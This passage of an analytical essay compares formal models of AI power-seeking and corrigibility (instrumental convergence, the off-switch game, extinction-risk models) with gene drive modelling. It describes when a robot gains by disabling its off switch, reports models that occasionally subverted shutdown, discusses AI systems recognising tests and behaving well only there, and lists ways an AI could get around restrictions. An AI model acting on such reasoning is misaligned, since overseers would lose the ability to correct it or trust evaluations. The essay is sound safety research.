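But a preference for having more decisions can make an agent reckless with its own survival. Gallow imagines a game in which the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six risk of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With at most ten rounds, the agent has eleven possible plans, one for each number of times it might play, from zero to ten. An agent that was equally likely to adopt any of them would play at least once with probability 10/11, and would survive only 47% of the time. Gallow also thinks it is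 unclear whether such a preference favours eliminating humans, because they may threaten the agent but also give it more decisions to make.

The last bias is toward keeping one's desires, a goal on Bostrom's list. Suppose an agent could choose between a and b with its present desires, but would certainly choose a with new ones. If it keeps its desires, it gets the better of two outcomes, and if it changes them, it gets a third. If it values the three outcomes independently, there is a 2/3 probability that the best is one of the first two.

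*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that abandons a goal does not violate this requirement, because it no longer has the goal. Gallow's calculation assumes that the agent judges the change beforehand, by the desires it would give up. The calculation is correct for an agent that chooses this way, so the dispute is about whether rationality requires agents to do so.

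### Which situations give more power

An older formal argument, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), comes closer to deriving a catastrophe. Thorstad describes their model, in which an agent divides resources among the regions of a universe and adds up the value it places on each region. If the agent is indifferent to a region, it is willing to drain that region's resources, and prefers to when it can use them elsewhere. So if humans live in a region the agent does not care about, it takes the resources they need. The derivation is straightforward, but the conclusion depends mostly on the premise that the agent is completely indifferent to that region.

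In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for the strongest conclusions he can draw while assuming as little as possible about an agent's goals. In his framework, each plan available to an agent assigns probabilities to the final outcomes. One situation gives more power than another if it offers every set of probabilities that the other offers, plus some extra ones. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful situation. If the wider range of probabilities extends the narrower one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the more powerful situation. For example, suppose there are three possible outcomes. In one situation they are equally likely, and in another the agent can raise the probability of any one of them to a half. Any agent that prefers some outcome to another will prefer the second situation.

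With some idealization, survival fits this definition. An agent that survives could do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died, so staying alive removes no options. Tarsney concludes that the verbal thesis contains some truth.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, however, and then the definition often gives no ranking. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could predict what agents with random goals will prefer. With four possible outcomes, his proof works like this. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other option lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. If good outcomes are worth 1 and bad ones 0, the best an agent can expect is:

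| The agent's goals | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are good and one is bad | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One outcome is good and three are bad | 0.33 | 0.50 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. Which option gives more power therefore depends on the agent's goals.

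The problem disappears for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no agent could do better. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, but how much an agent would risk to get it depends on its other prospects. Let the agent's best outcome be worth 1 and a failed attempt to seize power be worth 0. If the agent can expect 0.5 without trying, an attempt is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 50%, but if it can expect 0.95, the chance has to be above 95%.

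Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict more about an AI that could plausibly take over the world than about one surrounded by rivals of similar strength. He also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If everyone in a group of friends would agree to any pizza topping another suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and will not defer to each other.

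### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, presents uncertainty about goals as a reason for hope. In its model, a robot has the same goal as a human but is uncertain what that goal is. When considering an action, the robot can take it without allowing the human to intervene, switch itself off, or wait while the human decides whether to let the robot proceed or switch it off.

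Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a human who always knows what the action is worth will allow it when it is good and prevent it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average. The robot gains 2 by leaving the off switch alone, and in general it has no incentive to disable the switch if the human is rational.

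The reasoning is an instance of the statistician I. J. Good's result that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximizes it. The result gives the robot here a reason to wait for orders, while in Tarsney's paper it gives almost any agent a reason to acquire information, which is one of the traditional worries about AI.

Real humans make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

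$$0.9(1-e)\times 10-0.1e\times 20=9-11e$$

This is less than 7 once e exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. A robot that faithfully wants what the human wants would then do better to disable the switch. The limit also falls as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Human error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 18% |
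| 0.99 | 9.7 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 0.2% |

So the incentive to wait is weakest for a robot that thinks it has almost finished learning what people want.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticizes the original paper's assumptions about the robot's beliefs and human error as typically unrealistic. It generalizes the calculation to any beliefs and any pattern of error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The example here also needs only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its value if good, its value if bad, and the rates at which the human blocks good actions and allows bad ones.

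The two kinds of error have different effects. In this example, the robot has a reason to bypass the switch only if the human is overcautious. If the human allows a fraction of the bad actions but never blocks a good one, waiting is worth 9 minus twice that fraction, which never falls below 7. If the human blocks a fraction of the good actions but never allows a bad one, waiting is worth 9 minus nine times that fraction, and acting becomes better once the fraction exceeds 22%.

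### Mistaken designers and private knowledge

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the robot is misprogrammed. The robot's incentive to obey depends on its expecting a shutdown order to be informative, and a programming error can remove that expectation. In one example, the designers forget that an action could be harmful, so the robot is certain that it is worth +10. The robot then sees no benefit in waiting for a perfect human to decide, and if there is any chance of human error, it prefers to act at once. It would interpret a shutdown order as the human's mistake. In reality, acting at once is worth 7 on average, while waiting for a perfect human is worth 9. Carey argues for considering systems that would follow shutdown commands under weaker conditions, such as when one small, verified module works correctly, even if the rest of the design has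 errors.

The original game also leaves out private knowledge. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) addresses cases in which neither side can observe everything. In a small example, a robot can send a truck across a bridge. The robot knows whether the bridge is sound or weak, and the human knows whether the load is light or heavy, with even odds for each. Crossing is worth +10, except with a heavy load on a weak bridge, when it is worth −20. The robot can ask permission but can't explain what it knows about the bridge.

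If the robot always asks, the human allows light loads but refuses heavy ones, because the bridge is equally likely to be sound or weak and crossing with a heavy load would be worth −5 on average. This policy is worth 5 on average. If the robot instead asks only when the bridge is weak and otherwise crosses without asking, the human can infer from a request that the bridge is weak and allow only light loads. This is worth 7.5. The robot does better by sometimes ignoring the switch, even though both sides want the same thing and neither makes a mistake. If the robot could tell the human about the bridge, always asking would also be worth 7.5, and the robot would gain nothing by ignoring the switch.

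The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2025 that an AI might not value learning in the way the game assumes, and that even if it did, it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026) illustrates the second problem with a robot that infers a person's goal from an action, assuming the action is one of the best for that goal. Suppose only one action is best for the person's real goal, but that action and one other are tied for best for a different goal. If the robot starts with even odds and sees the shared action, its confidence in the real goal rises to 2/3, and no further however reliably the person acts. If the two goals recommend exactly the same actions, the robot learns nothing about which goal the person has.

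*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) drops the assumption that the AI wants what people want. A learner, called the child, earns a reward of its own and another for serving a supervisor, called the mother, who can interrupt it. In the world used for training, the child gains by switching the mother off if the reward for serving her is less than about 82% of its own reward. A designer who increases the child's own reward therefore has to increase the reward for serving the mother as well. In simulations where the child's own reward was large enough, it often switched her off in the arrangements labelled "STOP" but almost never in those labelled "correction".

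### What kind of corrections these were

Some of these corrections exposed a hidden assumption, some narrowed the range of cases in which a conclusion holds, and some reversed the conclusion.

| Change to the argument | Kind of correction |
|---|---|
| Counting shutdown as five states | Conclusion reversed at the fork |
| Replacing optimal agents with retargetable ones | Assumption of optimality exposed as unnecessary |
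| Asking which goals training would produce | Scope narrowed to agents that could easily have had rearranged goals |
| Giving agents random desires about whole worlds | Scope narrowed to three biases |
| Ranking situations by the outcomes they allow | Scope narrowed to situations that can be ranked |
| Letting the human err more than 18% of the time | Conclusion reversed in the off-switch game |
| Letting designers misspecify the robot's beliefs | Assumption of correct beliefs exposed |
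| Giving the robot and the human private knowledge | Conclusion reversed at the bridge |

The reversals are the easiest corrections to verify, because each changes a few numbers in a small model and anyone can repeat the arithmetic. The narrower versions of the thesis are harder to apply. Using Tarsney's result, for example, requires judging whether a future AI will have a realistic chance of near-absolute power, which his framework does not determine.

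None of these derivations could settle whether trained systems meet their assumptions. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) offers a little evidence about shutdown, citing a report that some leading language models, in simple test environments, occasionally subverted a shutdown mechanism when they had not finished a task. Turner's theorems are compatible with this, but so is the simpler explanation that training rewarded the models for finishing tasks. An experimenter could separate the two by independently varying how many options remained after the task and how strongly training had rewarded completion. The off-switch game applies to a trained system only if the system treats a shutdown order as evidence that its action is bad. Researchers could test for this by changing what the system believes about the human's reliability.

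On a favourable reading, these models did what Servedio and colleagues say proof-of-concept models should do. Bostrom's 2012 statement did not indicate that the case for avoiding shutdown might depend on how one counts the ways of being off. Once Turner and colleagues had written down states and reward functions, Thorstad could identify the step that fails and build a counterexample. Likewise, the off-switch game included a precise condition, that the human is rational, which critics could relax by degrees.

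The less favourable reading is that a theorem can give authority to claims that nobody has proved, as Grafen's did. "Most reward functions" sounds like a statement about probability, but it refers to a count of rearrangements. Turner and colleagues also went beyond their theorems and suggested that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They labelled this a conjecture, but a reader who remembers only that someone proved a theorem about power-seeking could easily miss the label. According to Thorstad, theorists turned to theorems because informal arguments had failed to persuade, which makes this misreading more tempting.

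The published exchange better supports the favourable reading, at least among people who work through the proofs. Gallow and Tarsney each found support for only part of Bostrom's claim, and each stated the assumptions on which that part depends. Tarsney says explicitly that he has not argued that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

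## Models of systems that have not been built

Turner, Gallow and Tarsney modelled agents more capable than any that existed, so nobody could compare their conclusions with the behaviour of such agents. Biologists have also modelled systems before building them. The best example is the gene drive, a genetic element that more than half of a carrier's offspring inherit. Models of engineered gene drives came before working ones, and the models have already changed some researchers' views on what anyone should build.

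### A gene that spreads by copying itself

Gene drives also occur naturally, such as the driving X chromosome of stalk-eyed flies. Homing endonuclease genes occur naturally in microbes, and in 2003 the biologist Austin Burt proposed engineering them into other species. *Heritable strategies for controlling insect vectors of disease* explains that such a gene encodes an enzyme that cuts a partner chromosome that lacks the gene. The cell then repairs the cut by copying the intact chromosome, including the gene. If this happens in the cells that make eggs and sperm, nearly all offspring inherit the gene.

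Suppose that mating is random, that the drive costs its carriers nothing, and that it converts a fraction c of the ordinary alleles it meets. If p is the drive's frequency, a share 2p(1 − p) of individuals have one copy, and they pass it on with probability (1 + c)/2 instead of 1/2. Its next frequency is therefore

$$p'=p^2+2p(1-p)\,\frac{1+c}{2}=p+cp(1-p)$$

If c is 0, the frequency never changes, as Hardy found. If c is 0.9 and the drive starts at 1%, it reaches 12% after four generations, 58% after seven and just over 99% after ten.

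Burt also suggested aiming the drive at a gene that the animals need, so that spreading the drive destroys the gene. As *Evolutionary decay and the prospects for long-term disease intervention* notes, it is unintuitive that such a drive can spread at all. It can if one working copy of the gene is enough for nearly normal fitness and conversion happens only in the cells that make eggs and sperm. Suppose that individuals with two copies of the drive are infertile and everyone else is unharmed. Then

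$$p'=\frac{p(1+c)}{1+p}$$

and the drive spreads until p equals c. With c at 0.9, 81% of individuals are then infertile, and a population that could otherwise grow fivefold in a generation shrinks by 5%.

This could be checked without any mosquitoes. Building the gene drive took another decade and a new tool, CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a sequence the researcher chooses. In 2014, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues described how to make drives with it.

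### Resistance and small releases

Conversion sometimes fails. The cell may rejoin the cut ends instead of copying the drive, and this usually changes the sequence enough that the enzyme no longer recognises it. *Transformative Approaches for Sustainable Weed Management* describes laboratory experiments in which resistant alleles of this kind appeared within one or two generations. Some articles concluded that resistance might prevent an escaped drive from invading wild populations, and a few implied that experimenters could rely on it as a safeguard.

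Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, turned this verbal argument into a model. Let f be a carrier's fitness relative to non-carriers, and let P be the probability that a cut leads to copying. While the drive is rare, nearly all carriers have one drive allele and one ordinary allele, so the drive's frequency changes by a factor of about f(1 + P) each generation, and it spreads if this factor is above 1. In published experiments P ranged from 0.37 to 0.99, and even at 0.37 a drive can spread while reducing its carriers' fitness by up to 27%.

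Resistance matters later, once the drive has created many resistant alleles. In one of their main examples, P is 0.5, the drive reduces fitness by 10%, resistance costs nothing, and someone releases 15 individuals with two copies of the drive into a population of 500. A simplified version with separate generations and no chance events gives these frequencies:

| Generation | Drive alleles | Resistant alleles | Original alleles |
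|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0% | 97% |
| 5 | 12% | 12% | 76% |
| 10 | 31% | 39% | 30% |
| 14 | 37% | 56% | 7% |
| 20 | 31% | 68% | 1% |

Resistance keeps the drive from taking over, as the verbal argument assumed, but the drive still rises to more than a third of the alleles. By the time it declines, it has permanently altered almost all the rest.

In a small population, chance can eliminate a gene drive that would otherwise spread, so Noble and colleagues ran thousands of simulations. With values like these, releasing ten individuals almost guaranteed an invasion. When they linked five populations of 100, one migrant every two generations was enough to make the drive nearly certain to escape the first population. The drive's average peak frequency stayed below 10% only when more than half of the population was already resistant.

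Esvelt, a co-author of that paper, had listed conservation among the uses of gene drives in his 2014 proposal, and New Zealand had since announced a plan to eliminate its rats, possums and stoats by 2050. In *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, Esvelt and Gemmell (2017) call the earlier suggestion a mistake. A drive released against New Zealand's rats would persist there for several years, during which a rat could stow away on a ship or someone could smuggle one out. Smugglers had already brought a rabbit virus into New Zealand to protect farmers from losses of at most $50 million a year, far less than the roughly $19 billion a year that rats cost the United States. Esvelt and Gemmell conclude that people should build self-propagating drives only against plagues such as malaria, and only with the agreement of every affected country.

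For conservation, some gene drive researchers prefer designs that stop spreading by themselves. In a "daisy drive", one element drives a second, which drives a third. Nothing drives the first, so half of a carrier's offspring don't inherit it. As it disappears, the second element declines too, and then the third. Champer, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive systems*, modelled another kind of drive, which spreads only above a threshold frequency, so a few escaped animals should not be enough to establish it.

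The invasion model alone did not justify Esvelt's change of mind. It covers drives that alter a population, while the drive for New Zealand's rats would have eliminated them. Noble and colleagues note that such a drive might die out before it reached anywhere else. The model also predicts only whether a drive will spread, not whether it will do harm. Esvelt and Gemmell admit that Eurasia might do quite well without rats, and much of their case is about smuggling, diplomacy and public trust. The model removed one reason for complacency, the belief that resistance would contain an accident.

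### From cages to the field

Andrew Hammond and colleagues at Imperial College London then tested a whole drive in a caged population of the malaria mosquito *Anopheles gambiae*. The drive targeted a female fertility gene. It spread quickly for four generations, but over 25 generations it gradually declined because resistant alleles that kept the gene working replaced it.

Kyros Kyrou and colleagues, in the same group, chose a better target, a stretch of the gene *doublesex* that hardly varies among mosquitoes. Most changes to it would leave a female with two altered copies sterile, so an allele that only escapes cutting would not help her reproduce. In 2018 they reported tests in two cages, with the drive starting at a frequency of 12.5%. Every mosquito carried it within 7 generations in one cage and 11 in the other, and both populations collapsed. In 2021 the group reported a similar experiment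 in large indoor cages, where mosquitoes of different ages could feed and mate more naturally. Those populations died out within a year, with no sign of resistance.

Nobody had released gene drive mosquitoes into the wild by March 2026, according to Target Malaria's *Common questions about gene drive* (2026). In August, Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* reported that gene drives were still in contained testing, and in November SciDev.Net's *Malaria control* described the research as nearing Africa. One project plans a release in 2029, according to the headline of Nation's *Gene drive mosquitoes set for 2029 release to fight malaria*.

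Gene drive models have guided decisions for years without a single release to test them on. This was possible because biologists already understood the components. Mendel's rule was a century old, and researchers could measure how often a cut leads to copying by counting offspring in a laboratory. They could also assemble the components and watch the whole system in containment, which is how they discovered that the first fertility target was a poor choice.

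Cage tests are also limited, because even a successful one provides little evidence about very rare mutations. Suppose that each mosquito undergoes one cut, and that one cut in a million creates a resistant allele that keeps *doublesex* working. A cage of 600 mosquitoes would have less than a 1% chance of producing such an allele in ten generations, while a wild population of 100 million would produce about a hundred in one generation. But researchers can use the same arithmetic to estimate how the risk grows with the number of mosquitoes, so they know roughly what the cage test leaves out.

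### What a model of extinction would have to contain

The hard question for AI is whether any model could play this role. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) try to answer it without taking a side on whether the risk is real. They start from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Suppose a town divides ten units of spending between food and medicine, and its well-being is the product of the two amounts. An official who aims only to increase food spending starts with one unit for food and nine for medicine. Moving to five of each raises well-being from 9 to 25, so the target works at first. Moving all ten units to food reduces well-being to 0. Kovarik and colleagues examine an extreme version of Goodhart's law, the hypothesis that virtually any goal specification, pursued far enough, would cause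 human extinction. The hypothesis leaves open how far that is and whether any real system could get there.

The argument they consider for it has four premises:

1. People will specify their values imperfectly, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are very hard to define in terms of physics.
2. An AI with a misspecified goal will have reasons to disrupt its environment, because it can alter almost anything or take it apart for resources.
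3. Extreme disruption would kill everyone, because humans depend on their bodies and their surroundings.
4. Restrictions will fail against a sufficiently powerful AI, because it could act through people or organisations, build copies or tools, tamper with the restriction itself, or do something its designers did not foresee.

They use a story about a rocket to explain what they want from a model. Alice has pointed a rocket at the Moon and expects it to land there. Bob replies that the Moon will have moved before the rocket arrives. Evaluating Bob's argument does not require an accurate model of spaceflight, which might need mathematics that nobody has invented. But the model has to include the rocket's direction, the Moon's motion and the travel time. A model with a stationary Moon is useless here, however accurate it is otherwise.

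Kovarik and colleagues apply the same method to the four premises to get conditions NC1 to NC4. They add two conditions that do not depend on the argument. The modeller must have at least tried to be accurate (NC0), and experts must be able to solve the model (FS).

| Condition | What the model needs | An environment that fails |
|---|---|---|
| NC0 | Someone designed or chose it mainly as a reasonably accurate picture of its subject | Chess as a metaphor for a war between medieval kingdoms |
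| NC1 | "Human", "harm" and similar concepts are not basic elements of it | An agent whose two actions are labelled "help" and "harm" |
| NC2 | An agent can alter or dismantle almost anything | Gather Town, a virtual meeting place full of inert objects |
| NC3 | Some outcomes stand for human extinction | A perfect simulation of a distant region of space without people |
| NC4 | It allows at least one of the ways around restrictions in the fourth premise | A model of the Earth built in the game Minecraft |
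| FS | Outstanding experts could find nearly optimal strategies and prove that they are nearly optimal | The real world |

The conditions are only necessary, so a model could meet all of them and still be uninformative. The rocket model, for example, would also need the Moon's diameter, which does not appear in Bob's argument. None of NC1 to NC4 follows from the other three. A copy of the Earth inside a shooting game, with a real person controlling each character, would fail only NC2 of these four, because its walls and furniture are indestructible. An AI could still talk the players into helping it, and what the players enjoy would still be hard to define. NC0 is about the modeller's purpose. A world exactly like ours in which advanced AI is impossible would meet NC1 to NC4, but nobody would choose it to model the risk from advanced AI.

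Kovarik and colleagues observe that each condition seems to make a model harder to analyse, so a model that meets all of them may be too complex to solve. Researchers could experiment instead, but informative experiments might require building the powerful AI whose danger is in question. They conclude that extinction from AI, whether or not the danger is real, might be invisible to current scientific methods.

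If they are right, the lack of a mathematical proof that AI is dangerous is poor evidence that it is safe, because the proof would be missing either way. The lack of a proof of safety is equally poor evidence of danger. On the Effective Altruism Forum, bgarfinkel points out that the people most worried about existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. When someone first hears of such a risk, a probability of around 10% can seem reasonable, and if nobody can analyse the risk further, they have no basis for correcting that first guess.

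### Are such models necessarily too complex?

The conjecture is plausible, but Kovarik and colleagues do not prove it. They show that meeting one condition does not guarantee meeting another, which leaves open whether a solvable model could meet all of them.

A toy world of eleven cells, each containing 0 or 1, helps show where the difficulty lies. Humans exist as long as the first ten cells hold one particular pattern. The eleventh cell is a lock. While it contains 1, the AI cannot change the first ten cells, but it can change the lock. The AI's goal is to set the first ten cells to the pattern it values most. If that pattern is equally likely to be any of the 1,024 possible ones, the AI opens the lock and destroys the humans with probability 1,023/1,024.

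In this world, humans are a pattern and not a basic element, the AI can change every cell, extinction is possible, and the restriction is part of the world it restricts. These features match premises NC1 to NC4, yet anyone can find the best strategy. So the premises are compatible with solvability, at least if one reads them literally.

The toy world does not attempt to be accurate. Nothing about real humans suggested that they would disappear if one cell changed. If they could survive any change to eight of the ten cells, the probability of extinction would drop to 3/4. The toy world also avoids the hardest part of the first premise. Its designers could write down the human pattern and make it the AI's goal, whereas the argument depends on people being unable to do this with their values. A modeller could instead assume that the designers specify nine cells correctly and forget the tenth.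 If the AI sets that cell at random, humans survive half the time. But the modeller chose this mistake, so the result does not indicate whether real designers would make one like it.

Biologists who build proof-of-concept models would probably object to NC0 itself, because they can check an argument's logic without an accurate model. NC1 to NC4 resemble what Servedio and colleagues call critical assumptions, but NC0 is a stricter requirement.

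Bob's argument illustrates the disagreement. If the rocket flies straight at speed v toward a Moon at distance d, which moves sideways at speed u and has radius r, the rocket misses when

$$\frac{du}{v}>r$$

Anyone can derive this without knowing the four values, and it confirms by logic alone that Bob's reasoning works for slow enough rockets. Kovarik and colleagues warn against making up a random number for the Moon's speed, which a modeller can avoid by leaving the speed as a letter. But the modeller needs the real values to learn whether Alice's rocket will miss. The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, has a radius of 1,737 kilometres and moves at about 1.02 kilometres per second, so the rocket misses unless it travels faster than about 225 kilometres per second. No rocket comes close to that speed, so Bob is right unless Alice aims ahead of the Moon.

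NC0 is therefore a reasonable requirement for a model meant to show what will happen, but too strict for one meant to check an inference. Kovarik and colleagues could accept this with little change to their position, since they already allow inaccurate models and ask only for an attempt at some accuracy. The practical problem is that the toy world has no equivalent of measuring the Moon, because nobody knows how to measure how much disruption people could survive from an AI that is trying to get its way, or how large a mistake in its goal would have to be to matter.

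The solvability condition can also be relaxed. Kovarik and colleagues accept that a model without exact solutions might still serve as a testbed for experiments. Noble and colleagues partly did this, simulating populations with many interacting individuals and counting how often the drive escaped. AI systems that can prove hard theorems should also let researchers solve more models exactly. But a simulation of the extinction argument would need an agent able to find the strategies that a very powerful AI would find. A weak agent's failure to get around a restriction would show little about whether a strong one could. Simulating a gene drive is easier because the drive always copies itself by the same rule, so the simulation does not have to search for strategies.

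Modelers could also choose a different outcome. A reader of *Extinction Risks from AI* objected on the forum LessWrong that literal extinction is an odd thing to study because it depends on questions that are hard to reason about, including whether aliens would trade resources for emulated human minds. A model of permanent loss of control could leave those questions out, but it would still need to include values that are hard to specify and restrictions that can fail.

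### Splitting the question into parts

Kovarik and colleagues suggest that it might be possible to get around their conjecture by dividing the question into independent parts and studying each with a model simple enough to solve. Some parts already have such models. The power-seeking theorems address the reasons an AI would have to disrupt its environment, and the off-switch game addresses one kind of restriction. The food and medicine example is a crude model of misspecified goals, and Kovarik and colleagues cite a more serious one by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In their model, leaving some of what people value out of an AI's goal can be catastrophic once the AI uses resources as efficiently as possible.

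Malaria researchers are doing something similar with real mosquitoes. Imperial College London's *Mosquito modification programme aiming to eliminate malaria receives US$15m* describes two separate strains, one with a change that blocks the malaria parasite and one with a gene drive. The researchers plan to test the blocking change alone first, which is sensible because there is no reason to spread a change that doesn't work. Duncan, in *Imperial-led project brings gene-drive mosquitoes closer to reality in Africa*, reports that mosquitoes modified in Tanzania have already prevented transmission of parasites that circulate there. But researchers can't learn from a small trial how parasites would evolve if nearly every mosquito in a region blocked them.

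This works only if the parts are independent, or nearly so. Gene drives show how badly separate results can mislead when the parts depend on each other. The table uses the same values as before, with a drive that starts at 3% and copies itself in half of its attempts. Without resistance, a failed attempt leaves the original allele unchanged.

| Fitness cost of the drive | Failed copying creates resistance | What happens to the drive |
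|---|---|---|
| None | No | Rises toward 100% |
| 10% | No | Rises toward 100% |
| None | Yes | Levels off at about half |
| 10% | Yes | Peaks at 37%, then declines toward zero |

A gene drive that reduces its carriers' fitness can still take over if no alleles resist it. If resistant alleles exist but the drive doesn't reduce fitness, it stays at about half of all alleles permanently. The two effects together eliminate the drive, because resistant alleles displace it only if carrying it reduces fitness. Noble and colleagues could see this because their model included both.

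The parts of an argument about AI may interact more strongly than those of an argument in evolutionary biology. Suppose that 5% of trained systems have a dangerous goal, and that a restriction stops 99% of harmful actions when the harm is accidental. If the restriction stopped deliberate harm equally well, dangerous goals would lead to an unblocked harmful action in 0.05% of systems. But a system with a dangerous goal may look for a gap in the restriction. If such systems always find one, the rate is 5%, a hundred times higher, even though both measurements were correct.

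Splitting the question still gives an upper limit, since in this example the rate can't exceed 5% even if the restriction has no effect. A lower limit is harder to get because it depends on how often the steps occur together.

Researchers can also model the premises in pairs, as Carey did by adding a programming error to the off-switch game. Four premises make only six pairs, so this is feasible even if modeling all four at once is not.

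### Mosquitoes in cages and AI systems in tests

A gene drive has a known sequence, and its builders can state in advance what each piece does. An AI system's builders know its code and can read every parameter, but the extinction argument is about its goals, which they cannot determine from the parameters. Researchers can count how often a drive copies itself, but they have no comparable measurement for a large model's goals.

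The people who ran the cage tests did not need a theory of whether mosquitoes could work out how to escape confinement. With AI, whether a restriction holds is one of the premises in dispute. Someone who accepts the fourth premise would not consider it safe to test a sufficiently powerful system in confinement, and someone who rejects it may see no need for the test. Weaker systems are safer to confine, and experiments on them can show whether the early steps of the argument occur. But they are not the powerful systems the argument is about, whereas Kyrou and colleagues caged the same drive that someone might later release. Developers can narrow this gap by testing each new system before it becomes much more capable than the last one they understood.

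A mosquito population evolves resistance to a gene drive whether or not anyone is watching, but an AI system may behave differently because it recognises a test. Suppose a system would misbehave in 5% of real situations, but recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those. A thousand tests would then reveal 0.5 failures on average, instead of the 50 expected if it could not recognise tests. More tests of the same kind would not correct this error, whereas a cage trial with more mosquitoes does improve the estimate of rare resistance.

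Olmo 3 already sometimes writes that it may be in a test, so this possibility is not remote. Unlike mosquito researchers, AI experimenters can change what their subject believes, as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about the grader. They could train copies of a system to believe that certain situations are real and others are tests, and compare how the copies behave. However, a system capable enough to cause concern may notice that the belief is false.
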